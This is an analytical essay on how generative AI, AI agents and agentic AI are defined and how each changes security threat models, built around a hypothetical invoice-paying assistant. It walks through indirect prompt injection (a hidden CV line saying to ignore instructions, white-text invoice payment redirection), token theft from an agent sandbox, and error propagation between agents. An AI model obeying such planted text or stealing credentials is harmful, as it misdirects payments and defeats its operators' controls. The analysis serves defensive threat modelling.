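# Generative AI, AI agents and agentic AI: what separates them and how the threat model changes

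## The parts of an AI system and what a threat model is

Generative AI is a model, or a product built on one, that produces content such as text, images or code for a person or other software to use. In the loosest common usage, an AI agent is a system in which such a model also chooses actions, such as searching a database or making a payment, and receives the results. "Agentic AI" is the newest of the three terms and has no settled meaning. Some people use it for any AI agent, some for several agents working together, and some for systems that need little human approval. Official bodies give conflicting definitions of both "AI agent" and "agentic AI".

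The vocabulary matters because it steers security work. A company that installs an agent wants to know what could go wrong, who could cause it and where to put the checks. The answers depend on where the system's autonomy comes from. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving. If it belongs to one component, a defender can test that component and apply the result to other installations. If it comes from the arrangement of model, software, permissions and people, the same component may be harmless in one company and dangerous in another, so a defender learns little from testing it alone.

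### From a model to a loop with memory

At the centre of these systems is a large language model, which for present purposes is a function:

y = f(x)

Here x is the whole input, or prompt, y is the output and f is the trained model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gets from x to y. Software turns the input into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model then samples new tokens one at a time, and software turns them back into text. Because of the sampling, the same x can give a different y.

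Training fixes the numbers inside f, and a call does not change them, so the model keeps nothing after it outputs y. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation with every request. A chatbot seems to remember the last question because other software has put that question back into the prompt. The guide also allows developers to write the model's past turns themselves, so the earlier replies in a prompt may not have come from the model. Anthropic has a beta option in which its servers, rather than the model, store the conversation between requests.

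The harness is the software that builds the model's input, reads its output and determines when to call the model again. For a plain chatbot, it can be a few lines of code.

A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search, a payment or a shell command, that the harness runs when the model requests it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. The developer supplies a list of tools and the input format for each, the model outputs a structured request, and other code carries it out and returns the result. A model that "makes a payment" has therefore only produced text in a particular format, and the money moves only if a program acts on that text.

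The execution loop repeats this exchange:

1. The harness sends the model the task and the list of tools.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool.
3. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool.
4. The harness sends a new input containing the original messages, the model's request and the tool's result.
5. The cycle goes on until the model stops requesting tools.

Bolin notes that Codex could make hundreds of tool calls in this way before control returns to the user. A system is a workflow if code written in advance fixes the order of its steps, however many times it calls a model. The developer's own code does not always show which kind of system it is, because Anthropic runs the loop for some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. A single request can then set off several rounds of searching and reading before a reply comes back, even though the developer's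 code contains no loop.

The last part is memory. The shortest-lived kind is the record of the current task, which has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. When the record in Codex grows too long, the harness compacts it into a shorter list of items. In an early version, the model wrote an ordinary summary for this purpose. Bolin writes that the newer version includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, so an auditor presumably cannot read that part of the system's memory. Longer-lived memory is stored in files. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from April 2026, mentions a tool the model uses to write context to files so that it can learn from it in later sessions. Such notes are self-generated state, meaning information that exists because of the system's own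 earlier outputs or actions.

Two equations put the pieces together:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = u(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

The subscript t counts steps. The observation oₜ is the new information that arrives at step t, such as an invoice or the result of a tool call. The memory mₜ is what the harness has kept from earlier steps and makes available to the model. The action aₜ is the resulting tool request, message or final answer. The symbol π stands for the whole process of choosing an action, in which the harness assembles oₜ and mₜ into an input x and the model turns x into y. The symbol u is the rule for updating memory. Codex mostly appends everything to memory and occasionally compacts it.

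The equations adapt an older formalism. Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents* uses one function to map an agent's internal state to an action, and another to map the old state and a new percept (an observation) to the new state. The second function doesn't need the action as an input because the agent's state determines its action. When a model's output is sampled, the state no longer determines the action, so the harness has to record both the model's choice and the observation that follows. By the tenth step of a task, the model's input can contain nine of its own earlier decisions.

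Wooldridge also observes that an agent that reads its full history can do everything an agent with internal state can do. Memory in this sense is a summary of the past. In a real system, the summary can leave things out and can contain things the designers never meant to keep.

Engineers do not agree on which of these parts make up "the agent". Bolin treats "agent" and "harness" as two words for the same software, and the model as something that software uses. Anthropic divides an agent into a session (the log of everything that happened), a harness and a sandbox (a closed-off environment in which the model can run code and edit files). It groups the model with the harness as the agent's "brain" and calls the sandboxes and tools the "hands". "Agent component" is a more exact term for a model with tools and an execution loop when these form one part of a larger system.

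### An invoice assistant built six ways

Suppose a company receives invoices by email, some from suppliers it has never dealt with, and wants an assistant to handle them. An engineer could build the assistant in six ways using the same model.

- A: The model reads the invoice and drafts a reply. A clerk sends it.
- B: The model gets one call, in which it extracts the supplier, the amount and the account number. Fixed code takes those fields and pays.
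- C: The model has tools for looking up orders, writing to suppliers and making payments, and it chooses among them in a loop until the invoice is settled. It starts fresh each time.
- D: As C, but a clerk approves every tool call before the harness runs it.
- E: As B, run nightly. The model also writes notes on suppliers, which the harness saves and gives back to the model the next night.
- F: A reader agent, a checker agent and a payer agent divide the work under an orchestrating agent.

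Configuration A is generative AI in the ordinary sense. Configuration B is harder to classify. The model has no tools and chooses no steps, and it outputs only three fields of text. Those fields would be a draft if they appeared on a clerk's screen, but in B they go straight into payment code, where one wrong digit can send money to a stranger.

C and D differ only in the clerk. The model may well produce the same requests in both. The approval step is in the harness, so adding it changes the code around the model but not the model itself. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)*, the documentation for a ready-made loop, tells developers to write the loop by hand if they want human approval of tool calls.

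The two equations cover both C and E, but t counts different steps in each. In C, t counts tool calls, and the memory starts empty with every invoice. In E, t can count nights, and the memory is the file of notes. E is a workflow like B because the model can't pick the next step, but what the model writes on Monday can change what the code pays on Tuesday. In F, each agent has its own π and its own memory, and one agent's action can be another's observation.

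The configurations also separate autonomy from authority, meaning the permissions and credentials that let a system change things outside itself. C and D have the same authority, since both can reach the payment system, but D has much less autonomy. A system can also have high autonomy and little authority, like a research assistant that searches and reads for hours without asking anyone but cannot change any records. In B, only the fixed code has authority, although the model's output determines where the money goes. A defender who lists only the model's own permissions would find none and might wrongly conclude that the model cannot do any damage.

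### Threat models, trust boundaries and prompt injection

A threat model describes what needs protecting, who might attack it, the routes an attack or failure could take, and the damage it could do. For the invoice assistant, the things worth protecting include the company's money and its suppliers' bank details. The possible attackers include anyone who can email the company. The routes include the text of an invoice, and the damage ranges from an embarrassing reply to a series of fraudulent payments. Even without an attacker, a model in configuration B that misreads a decimal point can lose the company as much money as a theft.

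The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a "logical entity", with examples ranging from a piece of data to a whole environment. The analyst has to choose the entity, and that choice determines which threats the analysis covers. If the entity is the model alone, the analyst will ask what text it can produce. If it is the whole assistant, the analysis also has to cover the bank credentials, the saved notes and the clerk in D, who may approve the fiftieth request of the morning without reading it.

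Within the chosen entity, the trust boundaries need the closest examination. These are the points where information or authority passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. B has at least two, one where a stranger's invoice enters the model's input and one where the model's output enters the payment code. C adds another wherever a tool returns a result, because the result may contain text that an outsider wrote. The notes file in E is easier to overlook because it looks like the company's own data, although its contents derive from what suppliers sent.

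Anthropic describes a case where a boundary was in the wrong place. The first design of its hosted agent service put the session, harness and sandbox in one container, so code written by the model ran next to the credentials. An attacker who could influence the model only had to get it to read its own environment to steal tokens, and could then use them to open new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but thought this relied on a guess about what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. Instead, it moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. For custom tools, a separate proxy now fetches the credentials from a vault and makes the outside call, so the harness never handles them either.

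A boundary may also cover less than its users think. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

The best-known attack across these boundaries is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input and the model treats it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. In the invoice version, the attacker uses white text on a white page to tell the model that the supplier has changed banks and that it should pay the new account. This is indirect injection, because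 the attacker never touches the system and only writes something that it will later read. What the planted line can cause the system to do depends on the configuration.

David C's main argument is that this problem is harder to fix than SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, so the database cannot confuse them whatever the input contains. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, which includes both the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice. Training a model to give priority to instructions, or marking which passages are data, can make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that any such method will ever remove the risk as parameterised queries did for SQL injection.

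He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. He concludes that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule he credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid configuration C, because a model that has just read a stranger's invoice would have only the stranger's authority, which does not include using the company's payment tool. The rule is attractive because it does not depend on the model spotting the attack, but it removes much of what the company wanted from an assistant that settles invoices by itself.

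An attack can arrive through the input without being a prompt injection. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that the model in an exploit against a coding agent had not followed instructions from the malicious website, and that the exploit came from the environment around the agent. He called it a "confused environment attack". A simpler example is a forged invoice with a false account number. It contains no instructions, but a model that extracts the number perfectly still helps the forger.

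### Where the words come from

Researchers were already disputing the word "agent" in the 1990s. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) required autonomy, social ability (interacting with other agents), reactivity to changes in the environment, and pro-activeness, meaning goal-directed behaviour. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed about ten definitions, found no general agreement and proposed that an agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time for its own purposes, and that its actions can affect what it senses later. They accepted that a thermostat meets this definition, but a payroll program does not, because its output does not normally affect what it senses later and because it runs once and then stops. Configuration B resembles the payroll program, while E is harder to classify because its notes come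 back as input. Franklin and Graesser also discussed multi-agent systems, using the example of Sumpy, a file-maintenance program whose parts separately explore, compress and back up files and put the program to sleep when the machine is busy. They regarded Sumpy as both one agent and several. In a textbook edited by Weiss (1999), Wooldridge reported that researchers broadly agreed that autonomy was central to agency but agreed on little else. He distinguished agents from advisory programs such as MYCIN, which took facts about a patient's blood infection from a user and returned advice, in a similar way to configuration A.

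The word "agent" is now also used for systems built on language models. OpenAI's function calling, introduced in 2023, let developers describe tools to a model in a standard form, and in late 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data. The adjective "agentic" became frequent only in 2024, partly through the AI researcher Andrew Ng, and the label "agentic AI" spread from the end of that year. The older definitions do not fully fit these systems. For Wooldridge, an autonomous agent controls both its internal state and its behaviour, and so can refuse another agent's request. A language model alone controls neither, because the harness determines what it retains and whether its requests run. The payer agent in configuration F may be unable to refuse the orchestrator, in which case Wooldridge would have called it an object,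 his term for a software component that does whatever other components invoke. However, one of the main proposals for what "agentic AI" adds to "AI agent" revives the 1990s idea of many agents dividing up a task.

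## The view that agentic AI means several agents working together

On this view, configuration F of the invoice assistant is agentic AI, while configuration C is only an AI agent. Both can settle an invoice and move money without a clerk, but F has a reader, a checker and a payer that act on one another's messages. Supporters think such a group deserves a separate term because it can fail even when every agent does its own job properly. The risk would then come from how the agents work together, so a company could not find it by testing them one at a time.

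### From a thermostat to a smart home

*AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025), a literature review, gives a detailed version of this view and sorts systems into three stages. Generative AI is the "precursor", which only produces content when prompted. An AI agent is a single system that adds tools, handles a narrow task with little human help, and adjusts to changes in its input. In the last stage, agentic AI, several specialised agents split a goal into subtasks, share a memory that persists across phases of the work, and coordinate through an orchestrator or a decentralised protocol.

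The review illustrates the last step with a house. A smart thermostat is an AI agent, because it learns the household's schedule and controls the heating by itself but does nothing else. A smart home is agentic AI, with separate agents for areas such as weather, energy prices and security. When the weather agent forecasts a heatwave, the energy agent can use solar power to cool the house before electricity prices peak.

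Sapkota and colleagues set out their criteria in a long series of comparison tables. The main ones are:

| Criterion | Generative AI | AI agent | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A prompt | A prompt or goal | A goal or an orchestrated task |
| Flexibility of goals | None | Low | High; divides and adapts goals |
| Memory | None, or a short context window | Optional | Shared between agents |
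| Tools | Not inherent | Essential | Available to the member agents |
| Several agents | No | No | Essential |
| Autonomy | Low | Medium | High |
| Example | Chatbot | Web search agent | System that turns YouTube videos into blog posts |

In the last example, separate components write the title, the description and the conclusion. In the software framework AutoGen, one agent can plan, a second can retrieve information and a third can write the report, while an orchestrator tracks which tasks depend on others. In ChatDev, another framework, the agents take roles in a virtual company, and a chief executive agent assigns the work and combines the results.

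### Failures that no single agent shows

The main argument for the view is that errors can pass between agents. Suppose F's checker wrongly marks a forged bank account as verified. The payer is supposed to pay verified accounts, and it may never see the invoice, so it cannot catch the checker's mistake. A test of the payer alone, with truthful messages, would find nothing wrong. Sapkota and colleagues give a similar example in which a verification agent accepts false information and other agents base summaries and decisions on it.

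They also describe "inter-agent distributional shift", in which one agent's behaviour changes the conditions under which another works. If the company gives the reader a newer model that writes longer summaries, the unchanged checker may start to overlook details. Agents can also wait for one another indefinitely, compete for the same resource or misread one another's loosely worded messages. Adding a competent agent can make the whole system worse. When something goes wrong, an investigator has to reconstruct several memories and the messages between them. An attack can also spread from one compromised agent to the rest through the same connections.

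A defender has to treat each channel between agents as a possible trust boundary. If each of n agents can send messages to every other, there are n(n − 1) one-way channels, so four agents have 12 and ten have 90. If all messages go through one of the agents, an orchestrator, there are only 2(n − 1) channels, or 6 for four agents and 18 for ten. Configuration C has no such channels, so it makes sense to record how many agents a system has and how they connect, whatever the system is called.

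Sapkota and colleagues offer limited evidence for this argument. They work from examples and earlier literature, and report no experiment of their own that gives the same task to one agent and to several. They also say orchestration can have the opposite effect, since an orchestrator can contain one agent's error before the whole system fails. Both effects are plausible, but then whether an error spreads depends on what the orchestrator checks and can't be determined from the number of agents alone.

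### How official bodies word the distinction

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on policy, reached a similar distinction using a different method in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). It identified the features that existing definitions mention most often and mapped them onto its own definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

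*OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account from PPC Land, gives some of the results for AI agents. All 18 sources mention objectives and outputs, and autonomy is also prevalent. Influence on the environment, adaptiveness and inference appear often, though inference is often only implied. Only 4 of the 18 sources mention data and input.

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post about the paper, gives the two resulting definitions. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs and contexts. Agentic AI "generally refers to" systems of multiple coordinated agents that break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over extended periods. These systems also work in less predictable environments, with minimal human supervision.

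None of the seven elements in the mapping concerns the number of agents, so the counts give little help in deciding where to draw a line between one agent and several. The OECD's phrase "generally refers to" suggests that it was recording common usage. The paper grades autonomy separately, in four levels based on a person's role in approving or stopping an action. Sapkota and colleagues treat a thermostat as an AI agent, but according to PPC Land, the OECD uses it as an example of autonomy without agency, because it runs by itself but cannot reason about goals.

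European bodies disagree more openly. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority CNIL, compared definitions from several of them:

- the European Commission;
- the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data;
- the Spanish and British data protection authorities, AEPD and ICO;
- CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital policy.

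*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) quotes a second Commission text, a report on the European agentic AI landscape. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency provides a comparison from outside Europe.

| Body | What it means by agentic AI | Can one agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Multiple coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives | No |
| EDPS | A system that coordinates multiple agents; an AI agent is a single system | No |
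| Commission, landscape report | A multi-agent system in which each agent performs a subtask | No |
| Commission, FAQ | A term some people use for configurations with multiple agents | Unclear |
| AEPD | One or more agents that use different reasoning patterns | Yes |
| ICO | Language models or other foundation models connected to tools | Yes |
| CIANum | Any program that uses AI models to make decisions or act | Yes |
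| Digital Transformation Agency | An orchestration layer that coordinates one or more agents | Yes |

The wording Darous quotes does not support his conclusion that institutions generally appear to agree on a multi-agent meaning. The phrase "one or more" agents, which also appears in joint guidance from six cyber agencies, includes a single agent. The ICO mentions tools but no number of agents, and acknowledges that definitions vary. CIANum does not distinguish AI agents from agentic AI, although it prefers the term "agentic AI". The Commission defines agentic AI as a multi-agent system in one text but only reports that usage in the other.

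Some of the agreement is also less independent than it looks, because Inria (2026) and Darous both cite Sapkota and colleagues. Inria, the French research institute for computer science, lists orchestrated multi-agent collaboration among the main characteristics shared by the definitions it chose. An Inria article that Darous quotes instead emphasizes autonomy in taking action.

A company's single coding agent is therefore agentic AI under the Spanish wording but an ordinary AI agent under the EDPS's. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition in any major treaty, statute or regulation, so for now the conflict mostly affects guidance. It would matter much more if a law attached duties to the term.

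### The trouble with counting agents

Two systems raise doubts about defining agentic AI as several agents working together. In the first, fixed code sends an invoice through three model calls, which extract the fields, compare them with the order and draft a payment record. The system has three specialised parts but very little autonomy, because no call can choose a different next step. Sapkota and colleagues' diagram of information flow in agentic AI is also a chain, from the input to one agent, then to another and eventually to the output.

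The second system is a single coding agent that can break down a task, choose its own steps and work for hours without supervision. It fits most of the OECD's description of agentic AI, except that it is only one agent. If "agentic" is supposed to mark greater autonomy, a definition that requires several agents wrongly ranks the three calls above the coding agent.

Supporters can answer the first case by noting that the review's tables treat tools as essential to an AI agent. None of the three calls has any, so the chain contains no agents. But this answer could also undermine the review's own example. The components that write titles and descriptions for the video converter are what Sapkota and colleagues call generative agents, which may not need tools either, and fixed code could call them in order.

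The coding agent is harder to reconcile with this view. The review's tables give AI agents a planning horizon of a single step, which was already doubtful in 2025. The review itself describes Anthropic's computer-use agent as repeating a loop until the task is complete, and it lists OpenAI's Deep Research, which combines hundreds of sources into a report, as an AI agent.

Its list of agentic AI has the reverse problem. Of the twelve systems on it, only MetaGPT and CAMEL have descriptions that mention several agents. The list also includes Voyager, which plays Minecraft, sets its own subgoals and invents new skills. AutoGPT and BabyAGI appear as AI agents in the introduction and as agentic AI in the list. Sapkota and colleagues seem to classify real systems by how much each system plans and adapts, and rarely by how many agents it has.

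It is also unclear what counts as one agent. In the smart home, the forecast comes from a weather agent. If the thermostat fetched the same forecast from an online service, that service would be a tool and the thermostat would be a single agent. A developer could also merge F's reader, checker and payer into one loop, with a prompt to read, then check, then pay. Sapkota and colleagues describe this technique, in which one agent works through several expert roles in turn. The merged assistant would have the same access to the company's money but would no longer be agentic AI by this definition. The same difficulty came up in 1996 with the file-maintenance program Sumpy.

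### Permissions and loops

Osmond and Jego find four recurring mistakes in official definitions, one of which is to define agentic AI by the number of agents. They compared eleven legal, policy and industry frameworks with the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. On their account, a system becomes agentic when software runs a model in an execution loop and gives it tools. One model with write access to a live database is highly agentic even if it never communicates with another model, while several models that only exchange messages may be able to do very little. The harm depends on how developers design the system prompt (their standing instructions to the model), the permissions, the sandbox and the orchestration code. Osmond and Jego argue that official definitions draw attention away from these design choices.

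The other three mistakes are describing software as if it thought like a person, treating autonomy as a scale, and mistaking stored text for learning. Osmond and Jego illustrate the first with the ICO's concern that an agentic system might get access to more personal data than it needs. They reply that this happens because a developer granted the access, so a regulator should examine the grant. They see a similar gap in the EU AI Act, which divides responsibility between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. A deployer can fundamentally change what a system can do by taking another company's openly available model, wrapping it in a loop and connecting it to a live database. In their view, the Act gives no clear way to assign liability for the result.

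They also warn that if regulators reserve "agentic AI" for the most elaborate systems, a single agent that already has tools and a loop may escape the rules. The merged invoice assistant shows how easily a vendor could use this loophole.

This is a strong case against measuring danger by the number of agents, but a weaker one about what the term means. The EDPS is free to reserve a term for a narrower class if the class is useful, even though Osmond and Jego call the plural definition a "categorical error". Their evidence for the correct meaning comes from companies that sell agents, and those companies have no special authority over the term. Their own definition also has some of the faults they criticise. It describes a system as "perceiving" and "planning" with "minimal human intervention", and it mentions guardrails but not permissions or sandboxes.

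Defenders of the plural view can best reply by dropping the claim that several agents are more autonomous than one, and counting agents only to assess the risks that channels between them create. Components would count as separate agents if each chose its own steps, kept its own memory and acted on the others' messages. The chain of three calls would not qualify, because none of its parts chooses its own steps. The coding agent would still count as a single agent, but this would not imply that it is safer.

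This version also explains the merged invoice assistant better. In F, the payer receives only the checker's verdict. In the merged version, the model that pays can still have the original invoice in its context, so it might detect a mismatch. But that model's input now also includes the supplier's text, so a prompt injection there can influence the payment more directly. The merger changes the threat model even though the assistant's authority stays the same.

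A defender who accepts this version would still start with each agent's permissions, as in C, but F needs additional checks. Sapkota and colleagues recommend authenticating agents, isolating their roles and keeping audit trails that identify which agent caused an error. The forged-account example also suggests sending the payer a false verdict from the checker to test whether anything stops the payment.

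Even so, the central failure is that the payer relies on a verdict without seeing the evidence behind it, and a single agent can do the same. After the harness compacts a long record, or when a new session opens with saved notes, the model may read that a supplier is "verified" when the email behind the note is no longer in its input. In configuration E, the bad message would come from the assistant's own work the night before.

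## The view that a system is agentic when it acts on state it produced

Configuration E of the invoice assistant has a single model with no tools, and it never exchanges messages with another agent. A mistaken note that the model writes on Monday can still cause Tuesday's payment to go to the wrong account. Some definitions of agentic AI centre on this kind of feedback, where what a system has done affects what it does next. On this view, "agentic" describes how a system behaves over several steps, so a list of its parts is not enough to determine whether it is agentic.

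### Definitions built around feedback

The IEEE, a professional association for engineers, states this view most directly on its topic page *Agentic AI*. The page calls the distinction between agentic AI and conventional generative AI "behavioral rather than architectural". A chat model produces text in a single turn. In an agentic system, the model's output becomes an action that changes something outside the model, and the result returns as new input.

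The page is not entirely consistent about this. It also names planning, tool use and memory as the capabilities that define the category, which comes close to a list of parts, and a control loop is also something an engineer has to build. The claim works better as advice to judge whether a system is agentic by watching what it does over several steps.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Agents of Chaos*, a survey of 98 sources on attacks against agentic systems. In their account, such a system pursues a goal through multiple steps, keeps state, observes its environment, selects actions and uses the outcomes in later decisions. They argue that this moves the security boundary from the model to the workflow around it, including its data, memory and permissions.

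*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) contrasts action that extends over time with a "single inference", or one call to a model. In its standard case, state lasts across steps, actions affect an environment, and an observer can judge the behaviour only from the whole run. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also examines an organised episode of behaviour rather than one act. On this account, waiting or asking for clarification can be highly agentic, even if little changes outside the system. An invoice assistant uses its history when it holds off paying again because its own record shows an unconfirmed payment.

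Other definitions leave feedback out. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes agentic AI as systems that autonomously formulate and execute a sequence of actions that invoke other systems and change their state. A program that used a model to plan ten payments and then sent them all without checking any results would fit that definition. It would still act on some state it produced, because every payment depends on the plan it wrote.

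### Workflows, agents and tools in a loop

Developers tend to start from what controls the steps. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang divide "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. In workflows, predefined code paths orchestrate the models and tools. In agents, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". They call this an "architectural distinction", using the word that the IEEE page rejects.

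Some of Schluntz and Zhang's workflows contain a lot of feedback. In the evaluator-optimizer workflow, one model call writes a draft, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats, so the model keeps receiving text that depends on its own earlier drafts. In another, which they also class as a workflow, a central model breaks down a task and delegates the pieces to other model calls. They stress that the central model determines the subtasks, rather than the developer defining them in advance. Control over the steps therefore seems to vary by degree even within their examples.

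Anthropic has since edited the post, which now mentions newer models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Its definition of an agent appears unchanged, because Willison quoted the same phrase in a December 2024 note also titled *Building effective agents*. A later, longer guide from Anthropic, *Building Effective AI Agents*, adds that agents adapt to environmental feedback and intermediate results. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from April 2026, defines an agent as "an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use", whereas the 2024 definition described a system in which models direct the work. The 2026 definition is narrower than the same post's explanation that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment together.

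The same post gives a good example of feedback. A user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit receipts from a business trip, and the company's expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude might ask permission to fetch the expense policy before trying again. The flag exists only because Claude submitted the claim, and it changes what Claude does next.

The shortest definition in common use is the one Willison (2025) had settled on by September 2025, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In May, Willison (2025) had heard Anthropic's Hannah Moran describe agents as "models using tools in a loop", after a day of conference talks that used the word without defining it. Two weeks later, Willison praised a version by the software engineer Solomon Hykes, who called an agent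 "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop" and drew an arrow marked "feedback" from the environment back to the model.

In Willison's definition, "tools in a loop" is the execution loop, and the goal implies a stopping condition. He deliberately did not require a user to set the goal, because one model can set a goal for another. He also left out memory, reasoning that the earlier steps of the conversation already provide short-term memory and that a developer can add long-term memory as extra tools.

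Not everyone uses the definition that engineers have agreed on. In October 2025 Willison noted that OpenAI's press material defined an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". That definition doesn't mention a loop, tools or feedback, and mostly describes how little the user has to do.

### A test that changes the state

The definitions that include feedback suggest a practical test. It is a reading of them, and none of their authors states it in this form:

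1. Find some information that exists because of what the system wrote or did earlier.
2. Change it and leave everything else alone.
3. See whether a later action changes without a person deciding in between.

The notation for the agent loop makes this more exact. At step t, split everything available to the system, oₜ and mₜ, into a self-generated part zₜ and the rest, wₜ. Write eₜ for what the system actually carries out, which can differ from the requested action aₜ if a clerk is able to refuse it. The system acts on self-generated state if some altered version z′ₜ gives

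P(eₜ | wₜ, zₜ) ≠ P(eₜ | wₜ, z′ₜ)

and no person decides what eₜ will be. The probabilities are there because a model's output is sampled. Two single runs could differ by chance, so a tester has to repeat both versions.

Suppose configuration C has paid €500 of an €800 invoice, and the payment tool has returned a confirmation. The tester changes the confirmation to read €800 and lets the loop continue. If C then closes the invoice, but would have paid the remaining €300 without the change, it has acted on self-generated state. The experiment is easy to run because the harness sends the record with every request, and the tester can edit it before it goes out.

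In configuration B, the model writes three fields and fixed code makes the payment, so changing a field changes the payment. But the fields are part of producing a single action, and nothing carries over from one invoice to the next, so zₜ is empty. The test therefore depends on treating the whole path from invoice to payment as one step.

Feedback can also go through the outside world. If B pays too little, the supplier's billing software may automatically send a reminder, which B reads before paying the rest. B's own mistake caused the reminder, without any person deciding to send it. If the supplier sends no reminders, the same assistant has no feedback. Franklin and Graesser accepted this kind of dependence in 1996, when they wrote that whether a system is an agent depends on its environment. Their example was a robot with only visual sensors, which stops being an agent in the dark. A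 tester therefore has to state the environment along with the result, and B fails in ordinary conditions.

It is also unclear how much a system must do before information counts as its own. A search result is in the model's input because the model issued the query, but somebody else may have written every word. Truong-Le and colleagues' phrase "action outcomes" seems to cover search results. A strict reading of the loop on the IEEE page excludes them, because a search does not change any external state. The cleanest tests use information that the system wrote or altered itself, such as a saved note or an account balance after a payment.

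### How the component and the property come apart

An agent component is a part that an engineer can point to, while acting on self-generated state is a property of a running system. The invoice assistant shows that either can occur without the other:

| | Acts on its own state with no person deciding | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an agent component | C | D |
| Contains no agent component | E | B |

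C and D differ only in the clerk, so if a tester changes the payment confirmation in D, the model will probably make a different request, as it would in C. But nothing happens until the clerk decides. The change in state therefore affects aₜ but does not by itself determine eₜ, so D has the component without the property.

E is the reverse, because its model cannot choose a step or run a tool. Suppose Monday's note records that a supplier has moved to a new bank account. On Tuesday the model reads the note beside an invoice that still shows the old account, and enters the new account in the payment field. Without the note, the money would go to the old account, and no person would see the payment details in either case.

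This is evidence that autonomy, at least in this sense, is a property of the system around the component. The company can remove this property from C by adding a clerk, or give it to B by saving notes, without changing the model. A security team that searched its software for agent components would find D and miss E.

E can prove only so much, because the definitions require more than feedback. Truong-Le and colleagues also expect the system to select actions, and Willison expects tools. E has very little choice of action and no tools, so most of these writers would probably not call it agentic. Under the test, one element that their definitions share is enough. That does not match how they use the word well, but it identifies a way for errors and attacks to persist from one night to the next.

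The result for D also depends on whether the clerk reads the requests. *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts. Suppose a tester alters the record in 100 runs, the model makes a wrong request in 80 of them, and the clerk stops 60. The altered record has still led to 20 wrong actions. If the clerk approves every request without reading it, he stops none, and D is effectively the same as C. To address inattentive approval, Anthropic's coding product has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews the whole plan once before any of it runs and can still interrupt. Users may review a plan more carefully than repeated prompts, but steps that depend on earlier results then run without separate approval, so under the test, adding Plan Mode moves D back towards C.

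### The objection from word-by-word generation

Every language model builds its output from its own earlier output, so the test may let everything in. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the model, M(Sₖ) is the next token, and ⊕ means adding it to the end. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Whatever carries over from one interval to the next has to be on the board.

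Levy and colleagues write about the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer, but they note that the model produces the final answer in the same way. They conclude that the tokens are the model's state, and that changing them changes the computation that follows. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) makes a related point about the model's internal representations, which the model computes from a context "increasingly produced by the model itself". So when configuration A drafts a reply to a supplier, a tester could change the fifth word and get a different sixth word, with no clerk involved. A is the plainest case of generative AI among the six configurations, so a definition of agentic AI that includes it doesn't separate agentic AI from generative AI.

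One reply is that the state must last longer than a single response. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) similarly requires state to persist between interactions. This requirement would exclude the draft in A. But C starts fresh with every invoice, so if an "interaction" means a whole invoice, the requirement is too strict, because it also excludes a system that chooses its own tools and spends money.

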